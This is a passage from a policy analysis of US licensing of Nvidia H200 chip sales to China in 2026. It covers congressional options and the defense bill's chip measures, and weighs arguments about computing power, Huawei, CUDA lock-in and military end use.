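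ECRA keeps license information confidential unless a committee determines that withholding it is "contrary to the national interest". Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026) reported that the lawmakers left out details of what had alarmed them because of these restrictions. The public therefore could not check the warning, and neither Nvidia nor the department had a specific claim to answer.

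Some confidentiality is justified because license applications can contain prices, delivery plans and customers' technical information that competitors would like to see. An exporter might also tell officials less if it expected its application to become public. But total numbers and buyers' names are less sensitive once a license is final, and Coons and other lawmakers needed them to judge the policy.

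The confidentiality rule also favors the majority party. A committee's minority leader can obtain the records alone, but the committee must decide to publish them, and the majority has more votes. Meeks and Warren could therefore read the licenses in March but could not release them. A Republican chair would have had a much better chance of getting them released.

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released license information on November 19. The committee said that he had exercised his authority under ECRA and called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the law's history. Its announcement does not mention a committee vote or a finding about the national interest. Mast may have obtained the committee's agreement beforehand, or he may have read the law as letting him act alone. If a chair can publish alone, future chairs will find it much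 easier to make licenses public.

The release contained answers to many of the questions Democrats had been asking for almost a year. It came six months after the approvals in BIS's May summary and two days after Nvidia said it had stopped shipping, so it was too late to affect most of the decisions it described.

### What Congress could do about the licenses

Each of Congress's options has a limit:

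| Action | Who can take it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Commerce to pause licenses | Any member | Commerce can refuse |
| Demand licensing records | The chair or top minority member of the relevant committee | Members must keep them confidential |
| Publish the records | The committee, after finding that secrecy harms the national interest | The majority party can block it |
| Subpoena an official | A committee, or its chair if authorized | It does not change any license |
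| Cut the department's funding | Both chambers, in a spending bill | The president can veto it |
| Ban or limit the exports | Both chambers, in a law | The president can veto it |

Only the last option would directly stop BIS from granting licenses. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds majority in each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats could not reach those numbers without many Republicans.

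#### Meeks's ban and Mast's review

Meeks and a group of House Democrats introduced a bill on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump's announcement. The bill would block sales to China of the most advanced American AI chips, including the H200, according to *House Democrats Introduce Bill to Ban US AI Chip Sales to China* (Roy, 2025). Congress had not enacted it a year later.

Mast took a different approach in his AI OVERWATCH Act, which Banks promoted in the Senate. The bill would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for a fixed period and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The H200 would be among those other chips, so BIS could still license it unless Congress blocked the license.

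Meeks's bill would ban H200 sales to China, so a future administration could not allow them without a new law. Mast's approach would let Congress judge each sale separately, so it could accept a small sale to a car company and oppose a large one to a company on the Pentagon list. It was also easier for Republicans to support because it did not reverse Trump's decision outright.

The 30-day review would probably stop few sales. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*, that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision just by voting to do so. Both chambers must pass a measure and send it to the president, who could veto it to protect a license his administration had granted. Congress has the same problem with arms sales, which it also reviews before they go ahead. Meeks complained several times in 2026 that the administration had used emergency powers to bypass that review.

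The review would be more useful as a source of information. Meeks and Warren learned about the first H200 license after BIS had granted it. Under Mast's approach, Congress would learn about a license before the chips could ship and have a month to raise concerns about a buyer. That might lead BIS or Nvidia to drop a particularly weak application.

#### The defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy for the US military, and Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Lawmakers often add unrelated measures because the president is unlikely to veto the whole bill over one of them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), for example, also covers intelligence agencies, water projects and forests.

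Senator Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate version of the defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). It was one of three export control measures aimed at China that lawmakers were adding to the bill. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

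The chip measures still needed the support of Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He signaled it for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was necessary, Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported. Faisal described the three measures as follows:

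- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also cover Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries, and create the 30-day review.
- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips that leave the United States.
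- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

House Republicans then published a text of the bill dated December 8. The bill would limit China and Macau to 50% of the chips that go to US customers, according to *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости. It would also require the Commerce Department to refuse every license for the most advanced chips to companies based in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries. The report does not mention the 30-day review, so it is less clear whether it survived the final negotiations.

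| Measure | H200 sales to China | Blackwell sales to China | Status on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS rule of January 2026 | Case-by-case review, with a 50% volume cap | Officials presume denial | In force |
| Meeks's bill | Ban | Ban | Not enacted |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Congress has 30 days to block a license | Ban of at least 18 months | Part of the defense bill negotiations |
| Defense bill | Licenses remain possible, with a 50% volume cap | Ban | Text published but not yet law |

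The defense bill would change little for the H200, because its 50% cap closely matches the one BIS adopted in January. Putting the cap in law would mainly stop BIS from changing it without Congress. The ban on Blackwell chips would have more effect, because it would stop Trump from extending his H200 policy to Nvidia's newer products.

Warren supported all three measures and summed up the first as "Don't send chips to China". That overstates the compromise, because BIS could keep licensing the chips she had criticized in May. She may have accepted it because Congress could pass a limited law with Republican support but not a complete ban.

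Nvidia had helped defeat an earlier attempt, the GAIN AI Act, by lobbying in 2025, with White House support, to remove it from that year's defense bill. At a hearing on December 3, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's bill and now said it supported the legislation. Huang said he did not recall the comment. Nvidia had meanwhile announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install tracking software, which would give it a head start on complying with the Chip Security Act.

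#### Hearings and the next Congress

At the end of the same hearing, the Senate Banking Committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear on December 17 (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, proposed the subpoena, and no senator objected aloud (Faisal, 2026, *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing*). Lutnick had withdrawn from an earlier public hearing and offered a private interview before he agreed to the new date. Warren had called for him to testify in June.

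The hearing was mainly about smuggling, not the H200 licenses. Senators wanted to know why the Commerce Department took so long to blacklist Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and whether Nvidia had influenced the investigators. Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said something had gone "badly wrong" in the department. Other lawmakers suggested taking away Lutnick's authority over export controls, withholding the department's funding or removing him from office. *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reported that a White House official said Trump "maintains complete confidence in the secretary".

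When Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, they will be able to choose the subjects of hearings, issue subpoenas and vote in committee to publish licensing records that Meeks and Warren had to keep confidential. To ban H200 sales, they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

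## Would selling H200s to China protect or shrink the US lead in AI?

Large H200 sales would probably shrink the US lead in AI computing power. Chinese chipmakers cannot meet demand, so most imported H200s would add to Chinese companies' computing power instead of replacing Huawei chips. Supporters of sales expect the US to benefit more slowly, as Chinese developers stay dependent on Nvidia, but Beijing wants to avoid that dependence. By early November 2026 it had probably let in only 30,000 to 60,000 H200s, too few to change the lead much or to show which side is right.

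### The case for selling

The Trump administration's main argument was that by selling China "not the best but lagging chips", the United States could "take market share away from Huawei", as White House AI czar David Sacks said in December 2025 (Advisor Perspectives, 2025, republishing a Bloomberg story). Officials believed Huawei could already match Nvidia's systems by linking hundreds of weaker chips. On that view, Chinese companies would get the computing power anyway, and US policy would only affect who earned the money.

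Officials also stressed that the H200 was not Nvidia's best chip. The administration planned to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art", according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* calls this "strategic obsolescence", in which the United States sells older but still powerful chips and keeps the newest for itself.

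Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made the fullest case for selling to China in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said China has about half the world's AI researchers and contributes more open models than any other country. He argued that those models run best on the chips their developers used, so if the developers move to Huawei, buyers in India, the Middle East and Africa who want Chinese models will have a reason to buy Huawei chips too. Huang called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". In October 2025 he said Nvidia's share of that market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Fortune (2025). But he did not ask for unlimited sales, and said the United States should always have the best chips, the most chips and the first chance to buy them.

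Some think tanks agreed. The Lexington Institute's *Global Dominance for U.S. AI Tech Stack is a National Security Goal* said that America wins the AI race "through global market dominance". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) argued that US controls had given Chinese chipmakers a market without American competitors. Its *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) said sales would divert money from those chipmakers and "bankroll R&D into next-generation chips". ITIF opposed the 25% charge because it would take away some of that money.

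The research argument is weak for Nvidia, which is not short of money. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, it earned an operating profit of about $64 billion on revenue of $96.2 billion. Its operating expenses, which include research, were only about $8 billion. Bloomberg Intelligence had estimated H200 sales to China at $10 billion a year, about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue in that one quarter. The extra income could matter more to AMD, which is much smaller.

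### The case against

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on technology policy at the White House under President Biden, argued in a December 2025 analysis that the US edge in AI "rests on one foundation: access to advanced computing power". He wrote that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so selling it chips would relieve the one shortage that holds it back.

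McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in a single year until at least 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally and each put its share in one data center, each center would be about three times as powerful as the largest then operating. BIS had approved the sale of about a fifth of that many H200s by May 11.

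After the January rule came out, McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* estimated that the rule would allow about one million H200s, increasing the computing power China installed in 2026 by 250% compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. This implies that Chinese chipmakers would produce the equivalent of only 400,000 H200s. Epoch AI's later figures suggest they would produce the equivalent of about 1.1 million, in which case the increase would be about 90%.

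He also worried about the precedent. If Washington applied the same 50% cap to Blackwell chips, it could allow 2.5 million of them into China in 2027. By his estimate, that would increase the computing power China installed that year by more than 1,000%.

Patel, who said he was unsure whether the sales were a good idea, raised a different objection with Huang. Anthropic had just withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Patel said that because an American company had built such a model first, other companies had time to fix the flaws before an adversary could exploit them. He argued that more chips could help a Chinese developer build a similar model sooner and run many more copies of it. Huang replied that China already had enough computing power to train such a model.

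### Limited sales, and the Chinese view of dependence

Some analysts think the number of chips matters more than whether the United States sells any. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that the important question was whether China would get "a few hundred thousand H200-class chips" or several million. AI Frontiers argued for sales that protect the US advantage in total computing power, and criticized existing controls for not protecting it.

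A rule based only on a chip's age puts no limit on quantity and allows sales of stronger chips every time Nvidia releases a new generation. The January rule caps quantity, but loosely. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s in the United States. On that estimate, the cap would be about one million chips, nearly twice the number BIS had approved by May 11.

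Some Chinese commentators agreed with Sacks and Huang about the effect of the sales but considered it a threat. In *To Buy or Not to Buy?*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article on the debate in China, a commentator surnamed Hu argued that Washington wanted Chinese companies to depend on American chips, and that this would weaken China's motivation to develop its own. He could accept limited purchases only if every order sped up China's technological progress.

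Hu's view partly supports the case for sales, because it suggests that dependence is a real risk for China. It also shows why the plan was hard to carry out. American officials had said publicly that the sales were meant to hurt Huawei, which gave Beijing a strong reason to restrict them.

The table below sets out what each side would need to see on four points where they disagree.

| Question | Result that would favor sales | Result that would favor a ban |
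|---|---|---|
| Do H200s replace Chinese chips? | Huawei loses orders or cuts its prices when H200s arrive | Huawei still sells every chip it can make |
| Do they reduce supply for US buyers? | Nvidia uses old stock, and American customers get their chips on time | American customers wait longer while Nvidia makes H200s for China |
| Does software tie buyers to Nvidia? | Chinese developers stay with Nvidia even when good Chinese chips are available | They move to Chinese chips within months |
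| Can Washington prevent military use? | Officials can find out who uses the chips and act quickly | Misuse goes unnoticed or unpunished for years |

### Is China short of computing power?

The debate depends on whether China already has enough computing power. If it does, H200s would add little to its abilities, and the United States might as well earn the money from selling them.

ITIF said that China had about a quarter of the world's data center capacity, compared with 44% for the United States, and that China had a surplus. Epoch AI estimates that China has only about 5% of the world's AI computing power, excluding smuggled chips. ITIF's figure probably covers all kinds of data centers, including many that cannot train a large AI model.

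Huang argued that China's cheap electricity could make up for weaker chips. He said that a company could link four or ten times as many of them, and that China had fully powered data centers standing empty. But China would have to make that many chips, and Huawei lacks the high-bandwidth memory to do so. Patel pointed out that plentiful electricity makes imports more valuable, because Chinese companies can plug in every chip they get.

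Huang also said that better algorithms had done more for AI than better hardware. That may be true, but better algorithms also let developers get more out of each additional chip, and finding them takes a lot of computing power.

The market evidence from 2026 favors McGuire's view. The sharp rise in asking prices for H200 servers and the huge orders for Nvidia's weaker RTX cards would make little sense if Chinese companies had computing power to spare. According to CFR, DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to computing power is its biggest constraint.

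### Did H200s take sales from Chinese chipmakers?

There is no sign that they did, and Beijing's rationing is one reason. Sacks said "They're rejecting our chips" on December 12, four days after Trump's announcement, referring to a news report that Chinese buyers would have to justify their purchases to officials. He said of the plan to take customers from Huawei, "I think the Chinese government has figured that out."

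Beijing kept limiting imports through 2026. Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise said Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware, according to Technopolis News.

ChinaTalk estimates that foreign chips still provided about half of the computing power inside China at the end of 2025. The August headline on James' article for Tom's Hardware, which said that "homemade chips corner the China market", is therefore too strong for the chips already in use.

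Even without rationing, H200s might not have taken many sales from Huawei in 2026, because Huawei could not make enough chips for its existing customers. A company that got 10,000 H200s would probably still have bought every Ascend chip it could get. This is the biggest weakness in Sacks's argument, because a rival can take Huawei's customers only if they can get enough chips to choose between suppliers.

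The effect could be larger over several years. If Chinese companies expected a steady supply of H200s, they might sign fewer long-term contracts with Huawei and put less work into its software. Huawei would then have less reason to expand. ITIF makes a version of this argument, and the 2026 evidence doesn't rule it out.

But Chinese subsidies would offset some of that pressure. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Beijing was considering up to $70 billion in support for its chip industry. That is seven times Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of yearly H200 sales to China, so Beijing could replace much of the revenue its chipmakers lost.

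Lifting the American restrictions cannot bring Nvidia's Chinese customers back if Beijing blocks the chips itself, which also weakens ITIF's argument. ITIF itself noted that China told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips in September 2025, after Washington had allowed sales of the H20. It took this as proof that the earlier US ban had given Beijing what it wanted.

McGuire also misjudged Beijing. He wrote in December 2025 that its refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Washington then offered the much stronger H200, and Beijing still kept most of the chips out for the next eleven months. A desire to protect Chinese chipmakers explains this better, though Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell.

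### Do H200s compete for factory space and memory?

The H200 and Nvidia's newer chips both need processors made by TSMC, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join the two, so making H200s for China could leave fewer chips for other buyers. *Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that some analysts feared the United States would lose more computing power than China gained.

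The memory shows how this could happen. An H200 has 141 gigabytes and a B300, Nvidia's top Blackwell chip, has 288, so the memory in two H200s is almost enough for one B300. The B300 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic as one H200. If memory is what limits production, the memory that goes into an H200 would therefore provide about 11% more computing power in a B300:

(141 ÷ 288) × (4,500 ÷ 1,979) ≈ 1.11

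On that basis, the 579,868 H200s that BIS approved would use enough memory for about 284,000 B300s. Those B300s would have the computing power of about 646,000 H100s, less than 3% of Nvidia's expected 2026 output. The same H200s would increase the computing power of China's new chips by about half. The critics are right that H200s and B300s compete for memory, but most of the damage to the US lead would come from China's gain rather than the American loss.

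This is a worst case because it assumes Nvidia would make all the H200s from scratch. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 in stock in December 2025, more than BIS had approved by May. Selling those would have used no new memory, although Nvidia could have offered them to American buyers instead.

Nvidia did make more H200s after restarting production in March. In August it reportedly held roughly 500,000, most of them on hold pending Beijing's permission. It is unclear how many were new rather than from the December stock. If all of them were new, their memory could have gone into about 245,000 B300s instead.

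Nvidia's total revenue rose from $81.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2026 to $115.8 billion in the quarter ending in October, so it was almost certainly shipping more chips, but demand still exceeded supply. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on overseas data centers could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year. According to Technopolis News, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the backlog of orders for newer chips such as Vera Rubin would keep total revenue from suffering.

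Kress had a reason to reassure investors. But if she was right, other customers were waiting for the supply that Chinese demand had used. That supports the critics, although Nvidia can't simply switch an H200 production line to Vera Rubin, which uses a newer TSMC process and newer memory.

The best evidence would be how long American customers waited for their chips, but Nvidia does not appear to have published those wait times. McGuire wrote that shortages, especially of high-bandwidth memory, would make it hard for Nvidia to credibly make the supply certification in the US rule, but that Commerce would also struggle to prove a certification false.

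The GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia helped defeat in 2025, would have handled the problem by giving American customers the first chance to buy. Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity entrepreneur who supported the bill, said large cloud companies he had spoken to also supported it. In ChinaTalk's *Trump to Sell H200s to China*, he accused Nvidia of fighting for "no restrictions on sales to China".

The United States bans exports to China of the type of memory used in the H200 when it is sold separately, CFR noted, because Chinese chipmakers need it. But each licensed H200 contains 141 gigabytes of this memory, so the approved chips would bring about 82 million gigabytes into China. Companies there could use it to run AI models but not, in practice, to build new Huawei chips.

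### Does Nvidia's software keep buyers?

Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's software platform. It includes libraries of ready-made code for the calculations AI models need, and tools for making that code run fast. Most developers use CUDA through a framework such as PyTorch, which turns their instructions into operations that CUDA runs on the chip. Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is CANN, which works most closely with Huawei's framework, MindSpore.

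To move a model to another chip, developers must replace the code written for the old chip, find new bugs and tune everything again for speed. ITIF said this could cause costly delays and that developers who had switched might not want to switch back. Huang compared CUDA to the x86 and Arm processor designs, which people have kept using for decades because so much software depends on them.

Patel doubted the tie was so strong. American developers already use several kinds of chips, he said, and Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google. He also noted that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China without stopping Chinese rivals from taking much of the market. Huang agreed that developers could switch but said it took a lot of work.

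Chinese developers' experience supports both arguments. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after failing to train a model on Huawei's chips, but by mid-May 2026 it had optimized its latest model for them. In April, Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first. Training is probably harder to move to Huawei's chips than inference, because one bad connection can interrupt a run on thousands of chips.

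Beijing's July plan divided the work the same way, with H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference. If companies follow the plan, many of their engineers will learn Huawei's software whether or not Nvidia can sell them more H200s.

Chinese developers have also stayed with Nvidia even though it has made few licensed sales to China. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which Washington does not let Nvidia sell to China. The export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens said the training may have happened in data centers abroad. The use of these chips weakens the argument that the United States must sell H200s to keep developers on CUDA. It is also a problem for McGuire's side, because it shows that the controls have not kept Chinese companies from using chips much better than the H200.

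Companies may also buy the H200 more for its hardware advantage than for its software. DeepSeek researchers found that Huawei's 910C performed only 60% as well as the H100, according to CFR, so the H200's lead over the 910C is probably larger in practice than on paper. Companies that buy Nvidia chips mainly for their performance may stop buying them when Huawei catches up.

Even if software does tie Chinese developers to Nvidia, it is not obvious how this would keep the United States ahead. Patel asked how building models on American technology would prevent cyberattacks by a more capable China, and Huang replied, "There's no guarantee either way." China's dependence would give Washington power over it if Washington could threaten to cut off new chips, but the threat would probably also push Chinese companies toward Huawei, as the restrictions on the H20 did. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting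 advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* called Trump's H200 announcement the latest "pendulum swing" in policy, and buyers are less likely to commit to a supplier whose government keeps changing the rules.

### Can Washington prevent military use after delivery?

The US probably could not ensure with any confidence that H200s sold to Chinese companies would stay out of military use. McGuire argued that the most likely buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, had documented relationships with China's military and security services, so the promises the US rule requires about keeping the chips from the military contradicted public evidence. He also argued that Commerce had few ways to prove that a buyer had broken such a promise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) also found the rule's conditions difficult to audit and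 enforce.

The Megaspeed smuggling investigation shows how slow enforcement can be. US agencies said they had begun looking into the Singapore company in 2024, but the administration did not blacklist it until November 2026, according to news headlines listed by CFR. Singapore's government cooperates with American investigators far more than China's does, so investigating who was using a server in Beijing would be much harder.

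Location tracking, which Congress is considering, could show that a chip had left the buyer's data center, but it could not detect a military engineer using the chip remotely.

Officials would also have few remedies if they found misuse. BIS could revoke the license and stop further deliveries, but it could not take back the chips or turn them off. Because Nvidia has already stopped shipping, the threat of losing future deliveries does little to deter misuse.

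The American Security Project, another Washington think tank, thinks the military objection is exaggerated. In *Let's Bring Back “Targeted and Precise”*, it argued that China had more than enough chips for its commercial needs, so it must have met its defense and intelligence needs long ago. The claim about commercial needs does not fit the prices and orders of 2026, but the claim about defense and intelligence is more convincing, because China's government can give the military priority when chips are scarce. A project that needed 10,000 H100s would use less than 1% of the computing power already in China.

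Refusing to sell H200s would therefore not stop the Chinese military from using AI. More chips could still help it if it wanted to run powerful models on a very large scale, or if it relied on models that commercial companies had trained. For example, it could download a model that Alibaba had trained on licensed H200s and published. The ban on military use of the chips would not prevent this in practice, because the military would not need to use the chips itself.

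There is no public evidence that the Chinese military has used a licensed H200, but so few have been delivered that this is only weak evidence that the license conditions work.

### Why so few deliveries say little about large sales

Nvidia seems to have sold about 89,000 H200s by late October, equal to about 8% of the computing power of China's own 2026 chip production. The uncertainty about smuggled chips alone is many times larger. So if Chinese models improved quickly in 2027, outside observers could not tell whether the licensed H200s were the reason.

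It is also too early to see the effects. The first sizable deliveries came in August, and installing the chips, training a model on them, testing it and releasing it can easily take more than six months. Huawei's decisions about new factories and software take years to show results.

Beijing also admitted small batches of chips where domestic ones were weakest and kept out those that might have competed with Huawei. Huawei was not damaged and Chinese AI made no visible jump, but because imports were limited in this way, those results do not prove that unrestricted H200 sales would leave Huawei unharmed or that a million H200s would be safe to sell.

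The 2026 results are better evidence about what Beijing will accept. Companies wanted the chips and Washington had licensed hundreds of thousands of them, but Beijing still refused most of the imports. A plan to win back the Chinese market needs Beijing's cooperation, and supporters of sales have not explained how to get it. The critics' case is also weaker if Beijing will keep out most H200s anyway, because a US ban would then make less difference than McGuire's estimates suggest. But Beijing could change its mind as its shortage gets worse, and under the January rule it could then admit far more chips than it did in 2026.
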